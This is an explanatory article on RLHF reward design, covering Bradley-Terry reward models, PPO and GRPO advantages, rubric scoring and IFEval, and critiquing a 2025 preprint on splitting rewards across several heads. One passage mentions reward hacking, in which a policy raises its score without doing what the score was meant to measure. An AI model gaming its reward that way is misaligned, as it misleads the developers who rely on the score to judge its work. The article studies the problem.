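# Constraint interference in scalar reward models: does a single score hide which requirement of an instruction failed?

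## How a language model is trained from a single score

Developers often train a language model on one overall score per response. Critics argue that this score does not show which requirement of an instruction the response missed, so the model learns to meet some requirements at the expense of others. This claimed failure is called constraint interference. Whether it happens depends on where the score comes from and how the training procedure uses it. Most of that procedure comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that use people's judgements of a model's responses to train it further.

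Suppose a clinic gives a language model a medical report and this instruction: "Summarise this report for a patient in under 80 words, as three bullet points, without naming the drug." The instruction has four requirements: accuracy, length, bullet points and no drug name. The model writes an accurate summary in three bullet points without naming the drug, but it is 95 words long, so it meets every requirement except length. What reward should the summary get?

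### From choices between responses to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how RLHF does this in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model.

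Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used the best-known early version of this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The label on each pair records only which response the labeler preferred. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

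In the clinic's case, a labeler might compare the 95-word summary with a 60-word one that names the drug, and pick the longer one. The label records which summary the labeler chose but not why. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they had labelers rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and separately mark whether a response satisfied the constraint in the instruction. However, the formula that trains the reward model uses only the comparisons.

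That formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that links choices to scores. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

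Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeler's choice. If A leads by one point and the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's until B eventually leads. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever made people choose as they did.

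Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs a single number. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model outputs this number at the last token of the response, after processing the whole text. Researchers call this single number for the whole response a scalar reward.

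### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model in training, the policy. Leaving aside an optional extra term that Ouyang and colleagues used to preserve general language ability, their policy maximises the average, over prompts x and its own responses y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The second term is a penalty that grows when the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* explains that one purpose of the penalty is to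 keep the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which developers trained the reward model. A high score may not indicate a good response when the response is far from that kind of text.

Training then runs in a loop. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens in those responses more or less probable. The quantity that decides the direction is the advantage: how much better a response scored than some baseline. In its simplest form the update for each token is

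change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

Moving the model's parameters along the gradient makes that token more likely. Training moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The size of the advantage scales the step.

Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network called a value function, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Lambert works through a short answer that earns a reward of 0.73 at its end. The value function predicts 0.45 early on, then 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and finally 0.73. With the simplest estimator, the advantage is the reward minus the prediction, which gives 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. PPO therefore gives different tokens different advantages,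 but the differences come from the value function's predictions, since the reward model supplied one number for the whole answer. PPO also limits the size of each change by stopping a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved past a set margin in the direction the advantage favours.

A forecast for every token is hard to learn when the reward arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives this as one motive for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the value function and so also saves the memory that a second large network would take up. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. For response i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

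Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the medical report, which score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token in a summary receives that summary's advantage. If the 95-word summary scored 0.5, each of its tokens gets −0.45, including the bullet marks and punctuation. Real groups are larger; the *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64 responses per question.

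Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses earn the same reward. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for mathematics in which a model scores each reasoning step, so the advantage varies along the response. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide these step scores.

### Other places the number can come from

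PPO and GRPO can use any procedure that assigns a number to a response. A reward model fitted to human choices is one such procedure, and three others are common.

The first is a program. Code can count words, count bullets or search for a forbidden name, and developers can use the result directly as the reward. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, gives the example of a prompt that asks for tips on managing stress in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The program checks each requirement, and the reward is 1 if the response meets them all and 0 otherwise. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a weighted sum of the results, so a response can earn part of the reward. The 95-word summary meets the bullet and drug-name requirements but fails on length, so it earns nothing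 under the all-or-nothing rule and two thirds of the maximum under an equally weighted sum. These programs do not check whether the summary is accurate.

A rubric, or checklist, covers more ground. It is a list of criteria, each of which checks one requirement, and a language model acting as judge scores the response on them item by item. In a May 2026 preprint, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give every criterion a weight and a description, along with required elements, expected keywords and a method of verification. Their rubrics hold five to ten criteria. The judge awards each criterion anything from zero to its full weight, and the reward is the total awarded divided by the total available:

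reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M),

where s is the score on a criterion, w is its weight and M is the number of criteria. If the clinic gave accuracy a weight of 3 and the other requirements 1 each, the 95-word summary would earn 5 out of 6, or 0.83. The individual scores exist at this point, and a developer could inspect them. The optimiser gets only the 0.83. Bhattarai and colleagues are explicit about this: their version of GRPO computes an advantage from the total, and that advantage "is broadcast to every response token".

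In holistic judging, a language model also acts as the judge, but it gives one overall judgement instead of a separate score for each requirement. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Under this prompt, the judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, writes a short explanation, and then chooses response A, response B or a tie. Developers can use these verdicts in place of human preference labels, or use a similar prompt to get a number that serves directly as a reward. The prompt lists qualities somewhat as a rubric does, but it doesn't fix how much each one counts, so the judge decides how much to penalise the 95-word summary for its extra words. The MT-Bench prompt also includes an instruction not to let the length of a response influence the evaluation, which is awkward when the user has set a word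 limit.

### Hard and soft requirements, and how IFEval tests them

A requirement is hard if a program can check it, such as a word limit, and soft if it needs a judge, such as a friendly tone. In the clinic's instruction, the length and bullet requirements are hard. The ban on naming the drug is also hard, provided that the program has the drug's brand names as well as its generic one. Accuracy is soft, because checking it means comparing the meaning of the summary with that of the report.

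Much of the research on following instructions measures hard requirements, and the standard test is IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) to avoid both the cost of human raters and the errors of language-model judges. They left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what counts as meeting them. The test has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement. Three types closely match the clinic's hard requirements: a word limit, an exact number of bullet points, and a list of forbidden words. Others ask for a given number of paragraphs, an all-lowercase response, output in JSON (a structured data format), or no commas.

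To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen requirements to a basic task. Random choice can produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find illogical prompts and removed them. They then had a model rephrase the rest and edited the results by hand. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that a small number of flawed cases remained, including a prompt that requires the letter "o" at least six times while its checker requires fewer than six. A few other prompts contain requirements that no response could satisfy together.

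IFEval reports two main figures. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all requirements that the responses meet, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which they meet every checked requirement. In the original tests, GPT-4 met 83.6% of requirements but met all of them on only 76.9% of prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%. The gap tends to widen as prompts include more requirements. If a model met each of the clinic's four requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all four only 66% of the time.

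Both figures come in a strict and a loose form. The strict form checks the response as written. The loose form also accepts a response that passes after the program strips bold or italic marks, the first line or the last line. It therefore accepts a response that fails the strict check only because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also accept one that exceeds its word limit.

Pyatkin and colleagues noted in 2025 that many leading models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval. These scores are a narrow measure. For one prompt, a model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, including the name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so an answer with the wrong year can still pass.

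Most of the prompts (56%) also have only one checked requirement, so no other checked requirement can interfere with it. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual extension of the benchmark, reports 305 original prompts with one requirement, 179 with two and 57 with three.

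## The claim, and the 2025 study that named it

In the 2025 preprint *Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective Instruction-Following in Large Language Models*, Eva Paunova of NVIDIA Research named constraint interference and tested a remedy, mainly on IFEval. The preprint begins with an instruction much like the clinic's: solve x² + 5x + 6 = 0 with the quadratic formula, show all the steps, stay under 100 words, and explain it for a high school student. The answer has to be correct, clearly organised, short and suited to its reader.

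Paunova sees two problems with training on a single score for all of an instruction's requirements. She calls the first constraint interference. When requirements conflict, such as a full explanation and a strict word limit, a low score does not show which one the response missed, so the policy learns slowly and ends up with poor compromises. She calls the second credit assignment ambiguity, where a correct solution that runs over the word limit receives the same penalty as a wrong solution in the right format.

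That last statement is too strong. A reward model can give those two solutions different scores, and Bradley-Terry training pushes it to do so if people reliably prefer one of them. The argument requires only that quite different failures can produce the same low score.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *Replay Failures as Successes*, a preprint from the same month, and call the problem "reward ambiguity". They point out that when a reward averages the results of separate checks, two responses can earn the same score while missing different requirements. They add that a lower-scoring response may meet a requirement that the higher-scoring one misses, so favouring the higher score can teach the policy to neglect that requirement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists "scalar collapse" among the standard limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models.

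### Three claims that need separate tests

Paunova's argument contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The measurement claim is that a score learned from overall preferences poorly reflects whether a response meets each requirement. A reward model might score the clinic's 95-word summary as highly as an equally accurate 75-word one, because the people whose choices it learned from rarely counted words. Researchers can test this without training a policy by giving the reward model two responses that differ only in whether they meet one requirement and checking which scores higher.

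The combination claim is that adding separate scores into one number hides which requirement failed and lets some requirements crowd out others. This could happen even if every separate score were perfectly accurate. With four equally weighted requirements, a summary that misses only the word limit and one that misses only the bullet points both get three quarters of the maximum score. To test the claim, researchers need to keep the criteria fixed and change how they combine the scores.

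The credit claim is that applying one number to every token of a response rewards or punishes the wrong parts. If the 95-word summary is too long only because of its last bullet, a negative advantage also makes the first two bullets less likely. Researchers can test this claim by keeping the reward fixed and changing how the algorithm distributes it over the tokens.

Paunova's "credit assignment ambiguity" belongs with the combination claim, although the phrase sounds like the credit claim. Her example is about which requirement failed, not which words caused the failure.

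A model can also trade one requirement against another for reasons unrelated to its reward. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses "interference" for a different effect, in which adding requirements to a task makes models worse at the task itself. Lengthening the instruction by the same number of words without adding requirements caused only a negligible drop. These results come from tests of trained models, so they do not show that a single score caused the problem.

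### Four scores in place of one

Paunova's remedy is to score four aspects of a response separately. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already built a reward model that scores several qualities and uses a second network to combine them.

In Paunova's design, a language model with 7 billion parameters converts the prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers. Four small output layers, called heads, each compute a score by multiplying these numbers by their own weights, summing the results and adding a constant, the bias. Together, the heads add only 16,388 parameters to the model, whereas four separate reward models of the same size would have 28 billion in total.

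The semantic head covers factual accuracy and logic. The structural head covers organisation and reasoning steps, and the format head covers length, style and presentation. The meta head covers safety, tone and suitability for the audience.

These are categories, each of which can cover several requirements. The clinic's word limit and bullet points both fall under format, so a low format score does not show whether the summary was too long or lacked bullets.

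Paunova trained the heads on 180,000 pairs of responses from public collections. Three annotators labelled each pair aspect by aspect, choosing response A, response B or a tie. Their agreement was 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each head learned from the labels for its own aspect through the Bradley-Terry model. On validation data, the heads predicted 91.3% of format labels, 87.8% of meta, 84.2% of semantic and 79.6% of structural. Paunova does not report how well an ordinary reward model predicts the same labels, a comparison that is necessary to support the measurement claim.

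A formula combines the four scores into the reward:

reward = −5, if R_meta < 0.7;

reward = (w_sem · R_sem + w_struct · R_struct) × (0.8 + 0.2 · w_fmt · R_fmt), otherwise.

Each R is a head's score and each w is a weight. A response with a meta score below 0.7 gets −5, and above 0.7 the meta score has no further effect. The semantic and structural scores make up the base of the reward, and the format score adjusts that base.

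The weights add up to 1. They can be fixed, or a small language model trained on 50,000 instructions with human-chosen weights can predict them from the instruction. Another small model estimates how strongly the requirements conflict, from 0 to 1. As this estimate rises, the semantic weight rises by as much as 0.3, while the structural weight falls by up to half and the format weight by up to 70%. Paunova reasons that correctness should come first when an instruction asks for something both concise and comprehensive.

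PPO then trains the policy for 10,000 rounds. In each round, the policy writes four responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the formula gives every response one reward.

### The reported results

Paunova started with standard RLHF and added the parts of the method one at a time. The accuracies below are prompt-level results on IFEval, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
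|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with one reward model | 41.2% | |
| Four heads, added as a weighted sum | 58.7% | 17.5 points |
| Four heads, combined by the formula | 64.3% | 5.6 points |
| Weights predicted from the instruction | 69.1% | 4.8 points |
| Conflict detection | 73.8% | 4.7 points |

The standard deviation across runs was 1.3 to 1.8 points. Paunova attributes 54% of the total gain to the separation into four heads. That share depends partly on the order in which she added the parts, and she reports no other order.

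She also varied the number of heads, using a plain weighted sum. Two heads, one for content and one for format, reached 54.3%, so this split alone accounts for three quarters of the gain from four heads. Six heads did worse than four, at 55.2%. Paunova blames overlap between the heads and too little data for each, but doesn't say what each of the six heads measured.

The full method also did better than standard RLHF on other tests. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 87.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 65.2% to 76.3% on HumanEval, a programming test. The average MT-Bench rating rose from 7.12 to 8.52.

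Paunova offers two further figures to explain why the method works. She attributes 78% of the failures under standard RLHF to constraint interference. She also reports a correlation of 0.76 between gradients and requirement violations for her method, against 0.34 for standard RLHF.

If all these figures are right, the largest gain came from replacing one learned score with a weighted sum of four. PPO received one number per response before and after the change, so the gain didn't come from feedback about which requirement a response had missed. The more natural explanation is that the number had become a better measure of the response, which would support the measurement claim. The gain would also count against a strong form of the combination claim, because a weighted sum alone produced more than half of the improvement. The next 5.6 points would show that the method of combining scores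 matters too. None of the experiments tests the credit claim, because none changes how the reward is distributed over the tokens.

Some peer-reviewed work is consistent with this claim. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that scores for separate attributes help a reward model resist reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The benefit appeared on data unlike the reward model's training data.

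### Was the comparison fair?

Even if Paunova's figures are right, separating the scores may not have caused the gain. Four labels per pair contain more information than one overall choice, and Paunova does not say which labels the baseline's reward model learned from. If it learned from overall choices alone, the more detailed labels could explain some or all of the improvement. Training a single head on the average of the four labels would have distinguished between the two explanations.

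The baseline also trained for less time, with 380 hours of computation compared with 530 for PPO under the full method. Scoring probably doesn't explain the difference, because the extra heads are tiny and Paunova reports that the method adds only 4.8% overhead at inference.

Standard RLHF also did surprisingly badly, scoring only 2.8 points above the 38.4% of the model it started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 46.8%. Best-of-16, which generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, reached 52.3%. Paunova doesn't say which reward model scored these responses. If it was the one used in standard RLHF, then its single score was good enough to select responses that followed the instruction, and standard RLHF's poor result would have more to do with the PPO training than with the score.

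A weak baseline leaves a lot of room for improvement. GPT-4 and even some small models had already scored far above this one on IFEval. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark with longer conversations and more requirements, describes frontier models as now close to the maximum score on tests such as IFEval. Paunova's results don't show whether the method would also help stronger models.

### The policy still receives one number

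Paunova argues that separate heads give clearer gradients. She writes that if only the format fails, the gradient flows mainly through the format path. That can be true while the four heads are being trained, but not when PPO trains the policy, because PPO uses the final reward and doesn't compute gradients through the reward model.

Suppose each weight is 0.25 and each score lies between 0 and 1. The clinic's 95-word summary scores 0.9 for content, 0.9 for structure and, at worst, 0 for format, so its reward is 0.45 × 0.80, or 0.36. Another summary has perfect format and the same structure score but is less accurate, with a content score of 0.79. Its reward is about 0.42 × 0.85, which is also 0.36. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish a summary that is too long from one that is less accurate, which is the ambiguity Paunova set out to remove.

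The example also shows that format has little effect on the reward. With a format weight of 0.25, going from the worst format score to the best raises the reward only from 0.80 to 0.85 of its base. Paunova states that format can reduce the reward by up to 20%. That would require a format weight of 1, but then the semantic and structural weights would be 0, which would make the reward 0 as well.

Conflict detection makes format count for even less. At the highest conflict score, equal starting weights become 0.55 for content, 0.125 for structure, 0.075 for format and 0.25 for the meta head. The reward then varies only between 0.80 and 0.815 of its base. Yet IFEval mostly tests form, and its prompts should rarely contain the conflicts this step is designed to detect, because Zhou and colleagues removed illogical combinations. It is hard to see why reducing the weight on format would add 4.7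 points on IFEval.

There are two partial answers to this. The structural head may detect some of IFEval's requirements, such as a given number of sections. A small difference in reward can also matter when responses to the same prompt are otherwise alike, particularly if the algorithm, like GRPO, rescales rewards within each prompt. Paunova does not report how the heads scored responses to IFEval prompts, so readers can't tell whether either effect was large enough to matter.

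### A threshold on a scale with no fixed zero

Another problem with the formula is that the preference labels cannot determine the bias in each of Paunova's heads. Each head adds the same bias to both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between their scores, so the bias cancels out.

This is a serious problem for the gate because two meta heads could rank every pair identically even if one scored typical responses near 0 and the other near 5. With a threshold of 0.7, the gate would reject most responses using the first head and accept nearly all using the second. The labels also compare only responses to the same prompt, so a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing on different prompts.

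Multiplication can also reward worse format, because nothing in the description of the heads requires their scores to be positive. If the base of the reward is −0.5, a response with perfect format gets −0.425, while one with the worst format gets a higher reward, −0.40.

Developers can set the scale of a reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their model's scores before PPO so that responses written by labelers averaged 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities before using the scores as a safety gate.

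*Safe RLHF* (2023) builds the boundary between safe and unsafe responses into training. People label each response as safe or unsafe as well as comparing pairs, and the loss pushes the scores of the two groups to opposite sides of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows that this can fail, using an example with about five responses in which the comparisons outweigh the labels and a response labelled safe scores slightly on the unsafe side.

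*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes combining several rewards by centring each one, applying the logistic function, taking the logarithm and adding up the results. The sum corresponds to the probability that a response is good in every respect. Very high scores on one quality add little, so they can't easily make up for a failure on another.

Paunova doesn't describe such a step. She may have used one and left it out of the paper, but without it the printed formula doesn't define a usable reward.

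### Figures that do not fit together

Several of the reported numbers conflict with IFEval. Paunova breaks down her method's accuracy by the number of requirements in a prompt: 89.4% for one or two, 76.8% for three or four, 58.2% for five or six, and 34.1% for seven or more. But IFEval prompts have at most three. Applied to the prompt counts from Dussolle and colleagues, her breakdown gives an overall accuracy of 88%, not the 73.8% in her table. Even if the model had failed every prompt with three requirements, it would have scored 80%. The breakdown may come from another set of prompts, but she does not mention one.

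The 78% figure for constraint interference has the same problem. Paunova describes interference as meeting one requirement while missing another, but doesn't say how she counted it. At 41.2% accuracy, the baseline fails about 318 prompts. Only 236 IFEval prompts have more than one checked requirement, so at most 74% of the failures could fit that description. The share could be higher if she also counted something IFEval doesn't check, such as whether the answer was correct, but she would then need to explain how she judged it.

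Such failures would not be good evidence of interference in any case. A model that independently meets each of two requirements 60% of the time would fail on 64% of prompts. In three quarters of those failures, it would meet one requirement and miss the other, even though neither requirement affected the other. To show interference, Paunova would have to show that meeting one requirement made the model less likely to meet the other.

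Paunova doesn't define the correlation of 0.76 either. She doesn't say which gradient she measured, for which parameters, or how she turned a violation into a number.

She reports an effect size, Cohen's d, of 8.97 for the improvement on IFEval. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. The published table shows a gap of 32.6 points and standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.8, which gives a d of about 19. If the table mistakenly lists standard errors instead, d would be about 8.6, which is closer but still doesn't match. The improvement is very large on any of these calculations, so the error matters mainly because it suggests the statistic didn't come from the published table.

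Other inconsistencies lie within the paper:

- Paunova describes the four heads as producing uncorrelated signals, but reports a correlation of 0.35 between them.
- She gives the accuracy of a plain weighted sum as 68.2% in one place and 58.7% in another. The higher figure may include predicted weights and conflict detection, which together add exactly the missing 9.5 points in the ablation. She does not say so, and it would be unusual for the gains to add up to the decimal when runs differ by more than a point.
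- She puts the cost of labelling at $18,000 for 180,000 pairs. If three annotators each spent one minute on every pair, they would have worked 9,000 hours for $2 an hour.

### Review, code and replication

The preprint is on Optimization Online, an archive whose coordinators check submissions for relevance but do not usually assess their quality or correctness. The preprint's entry there has no reference to a published version.

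Paunova promises the full code, the trained models and the instructions given to annotators. An unofficial mirror of what appears to be the code repository, Paunova's *CONSTRAINT DECOMPOSITION for Multi Objective RLHF* (2024), describes the project as early-stage and unpublished. It includes commands for training the reward model and running PPO, but users must supply the labelled data for the reward model, and the repository lists no releases. The mirror may be older than the paper, so it doesn't prove that the promised material is missing.

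Paunova's companion survey from the same month, *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), repeats the 73.8% and 41.2% figures without new experiments. It adds the reservation that splitting a reward assumes its parts separate cleanly, which may not be true of qualities such as how engaging a response is. Searches by title found no peer-reviewed version of the original study, no replication and no reply by Paunova to criticism, although a replication could exist under another title.

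## Theory: what an overall preference says about one requirement

When two failures earn the same score, no formula applied to that score can determine which one occurred. With the clinic's weights of 3 for accuracy and 1 for each other requirement, an accurate summary that misses the other three requirements earns 3 points out of 6, and so does an inaccurate summary that meets them. There are 16 ways to meet or miss four requirements, but these weights produce only seven scores.

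In principle, a developer can avoid such collisions. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, every combination of passed and failed requirements has its own total, so a program could work out from the score which requirements failed. Bhattarai and colleagues note that a rubric can produce as many reward levels as there are combinations of criterion scores, provided the weighted sums don't coincide. But weights are supposed to reflect importance, and a developer who chose them to make scores decodable would no longer be setting them by importance. Errors in the scores would also make neighbouring totals hard to tell apart.

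A reward model trained on preferences has a harder task because it must infer both the weights and the separate results from people's choices between whole responses. The measurement claim depends on how much those choices reveal about each requirement.

### How much one comparison reveals

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) quantify this loss in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They train language models on creative writing and health questions, using a judge that compares two responses on one criterion at a time. A later section covers their training results. Their appendix compares judging one criterion at a time with giving a single overall verdict.

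Let Δ be the difference in quality between two responses on one requirement, such as length. A direct judge compares the responses on that requirement alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the judge prefers the first response is

P_direct = σ(βΔ),

where β controls how strongly the judge reacts to a given difference. An overall judge weighs all the requirements together. If α is the weight on length, and Z is the weighted sum of the differences on everything else, the probability becomes

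P_overall = σ( β(αΔ + Z) ).

The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose β is 1, all four requirements count equally, and the clinic's 60-word summary leads its 95-word summary by two points on length but trails by two on naming the drug. A judge who looks only at length prefers the shorter summary 88% of the time. For an overall judge, the lead on length adds half a point and the deficit on the drug's name subtracts half a point, so the judge prefers the shorter summary only 50% of the time.

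Motwani and colleagues then ask how much one choice reveals about Δ, using a standard measure called Fisher information. An outcome carries a lot of information about an unknown quantity if a small change in that quantity would noticeably change the outcome's probability. For a choice with probability p,

I = (dp/dΔ)² / ( p(1 − p) ).

The numerator measures how fast the probability changes with Δ, and the denominator is the variance of the outcome. Information adds up over independent comparisons, so if each comparison carries half as much information, an equally precise estimate requires twice as many comparisons.

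The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). For the direct judge, dp/dΔ is therefore β · p(1 − p). For the overall judge there is an extra factor of α, because Δ reaches the verdict only after multiplication by its weight. Substituting these slopes gives

I_direct = β² · P_direct(1 − P_direct),

I_overall = β² · α² · P_overall(1 − P_overall),

and hence

I_overall / I_direct = α² · [ P_overall(1 − P_overall) ] / [ P_direct(1 − P_direct) ].

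Motwani and colleagues call this result criterion dilution. If both judges are at even odds, the two variances cancel and the ratio is α². With K equal requirements, α is 1/K and the ratio is 1/K². With four, one overall comparison carries 1/16 as much information about length as a direct comparison.

The ratio changes as the probabilities move away from even odds. For four equal requirements, it stays between about 1/44 and 1/6 if both probabilities are between 10% and 90%.

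The factor of 16 overstates the practical saving, because a developer who wants to know about all four requirements needs four direct comparisons for each pair. Four overall comparisons give 4/16, or a quarter, as much information about each requirement as one direct comparison. Direct comparison therefore gives four times as much information for the same number of judgements.

The result also assumes that people and models react less to each requirement as the list gets longer. Motwani and colleagues give both judges the same β and make the overall judge's weights add up to 1, so a two-point difference in length shrinks to half a point for the overall judge, even if the summaries are otherwise identical. But a real labeler who noticed that only one of two otherwise identical summaries broke the word limit might reject it as reliably as a labeler told to check length, in which case there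 would be no dilution. Only experiments can show how common the assumed behavior is.

Fisher information isn't always the right measure for hard requirements either. It measures how precisely one can estimate the size of a difference, whereas the clinic mainly wants to know whether a summary is within 80 words. Suppose one of two summaries leads by six points on length and they are otherwise equal. A direct judge picks it more than 99% of the time, which shows that it is better on length but reveals little about the size of the lead. By this measure, the overall comparison then carries nearly four times as much information as the direct one, even though a developer would do better to count the words.

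In another respect, the calculation overstates what an overall choice reveals about one requirement, as Motwani and colleagues point out, because it treats Z, the combined effect of the other requirements, as fixed. In the example where the overall choice is a coin toss, the formula still gives that choice about a seventh of the information in a direct comparison, but only someone who already knew how much the drug's name had counted against the shorter summary could use that information. The choice depends only on the sum αΔ + Z, so if Z is unknown, repeating the same comparison a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the sum without separating its parts.

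Motwani and colleagues describe the analysis as informal. The algebra is sound, but it covers only one comparison between two responses. It doesn't show how well a reward model learns from thousands of different pairs, or how a policy trained on its scores behaves.

### Averaging the errors of separate scores

Bhattarai and colleagues give a different argument for scoring requirements separately, based on the errors a judge makes. Suppose that the judge's score on each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, contains a random error with an average of zero and a variance of τ². If the errors are independent, the weighted total has an error variance of

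τ² / M_eff, where M_eff = (w₁ + … + w_M)² / (w₁² + … + w_M²).

M_eff is the effective number of criteria. Four equal weights give 4. The clinic's weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 36/12, or 3, because the total depends more on the accuracy score than on the others. If a typical error on one criterion is 0.2, the typical error in the total is 0.10 with equal weights and about 0.12 with the clinic's.

Bhattarai and colleagues add that shared errors do not average out. A judge that overrates confident writing, for example, may raise the score on every criterion. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, a standard extension of the formula gives a variance of τ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M_eff). At a correlation of 0.5, four equal criteria reduce the variance by only 37.5%, compared with 75% with independent errors, and no number of criteria can reduce it by more than half. Shared errors are a real possibility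 in their own system because one model scores all the criteria in a single structured output.

They conclude that scoring each criterion separately is better than making a single overall judgement when the errors are at least partly independent. The conclusion also requires the overall judgement to be about as noisy as a score on one criterion, which the formula doesn't establish. A careful overall judge might already average out some of the same errors.

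Averaging over more criteria also makes the total more precise, but it makes a single failure harder to see. With four equal criteria and a typical error of 0.2 on each, the typical error in the total is 0.1, and missing one requirement lowers the total by 0.25, or 2.5 times that error. With 16 criteria, the typical error in the total falls to 0.05, but missing one requirement lowers the total by only 0.0625, or 1.25 times that error.

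### What many different comparisons can teach

The argument for dilution is weaker when a reward model learns from many different pairs, because overall preferences could then be enough to learn how much each requirement matters. Similarly, a shopper could work out the price of each item from only the totals of enough different baskets.

Preferences can work in the same way. Suppose that people value keeping to the word limit at one point and leaving out the drug's name at two, but a researcher sees only their overall choices. When one summary meets both requirements and the other meets neither, people choose the first 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of three points. When one summary leaves out the name but runs long, and the other keeps to the limit but names the drug, they choose the first 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of one point. The two values add up to three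 and differ by one, so leaving out the name must be worth two points and keeping to the limit one, even though neither comparison tested a requirement on its own.

Robotics researchers have long relied on overall preferences to learn about individual features. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes existing methods that start from a hand-written list of features of a robot's path and use pairwise comparisons to learn how much a user cares about each one. The paper's own method also uses a neural network to learn extra features from the same comparisons. In a driving task, the extra feature made the model better at predicting people's choices.

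A language reward model has no such list. It must detect from the prompt and the text that a word limit exists and that the response exceeds it, and then learn how much people mind. The training pairs also have to vary length and accuracy separately, because if the longer summaries are nearly always the more accurate ones, the model can't tell how much people value each. Even when these conditions are met, dilution affects how many comparisons the model needs.

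*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) combines the two kinds of evidence. People compare two examples overall and also feature by feature; in one task the examples are mushrooms that differ in features such as size and colour. The training loss is a weighted sum of the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the overall comparison and a corresponding loss for the individual features. The method assumes the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. It still produces an overall reward, so a developer can ask people about separate requirements and still give the policy a single score.

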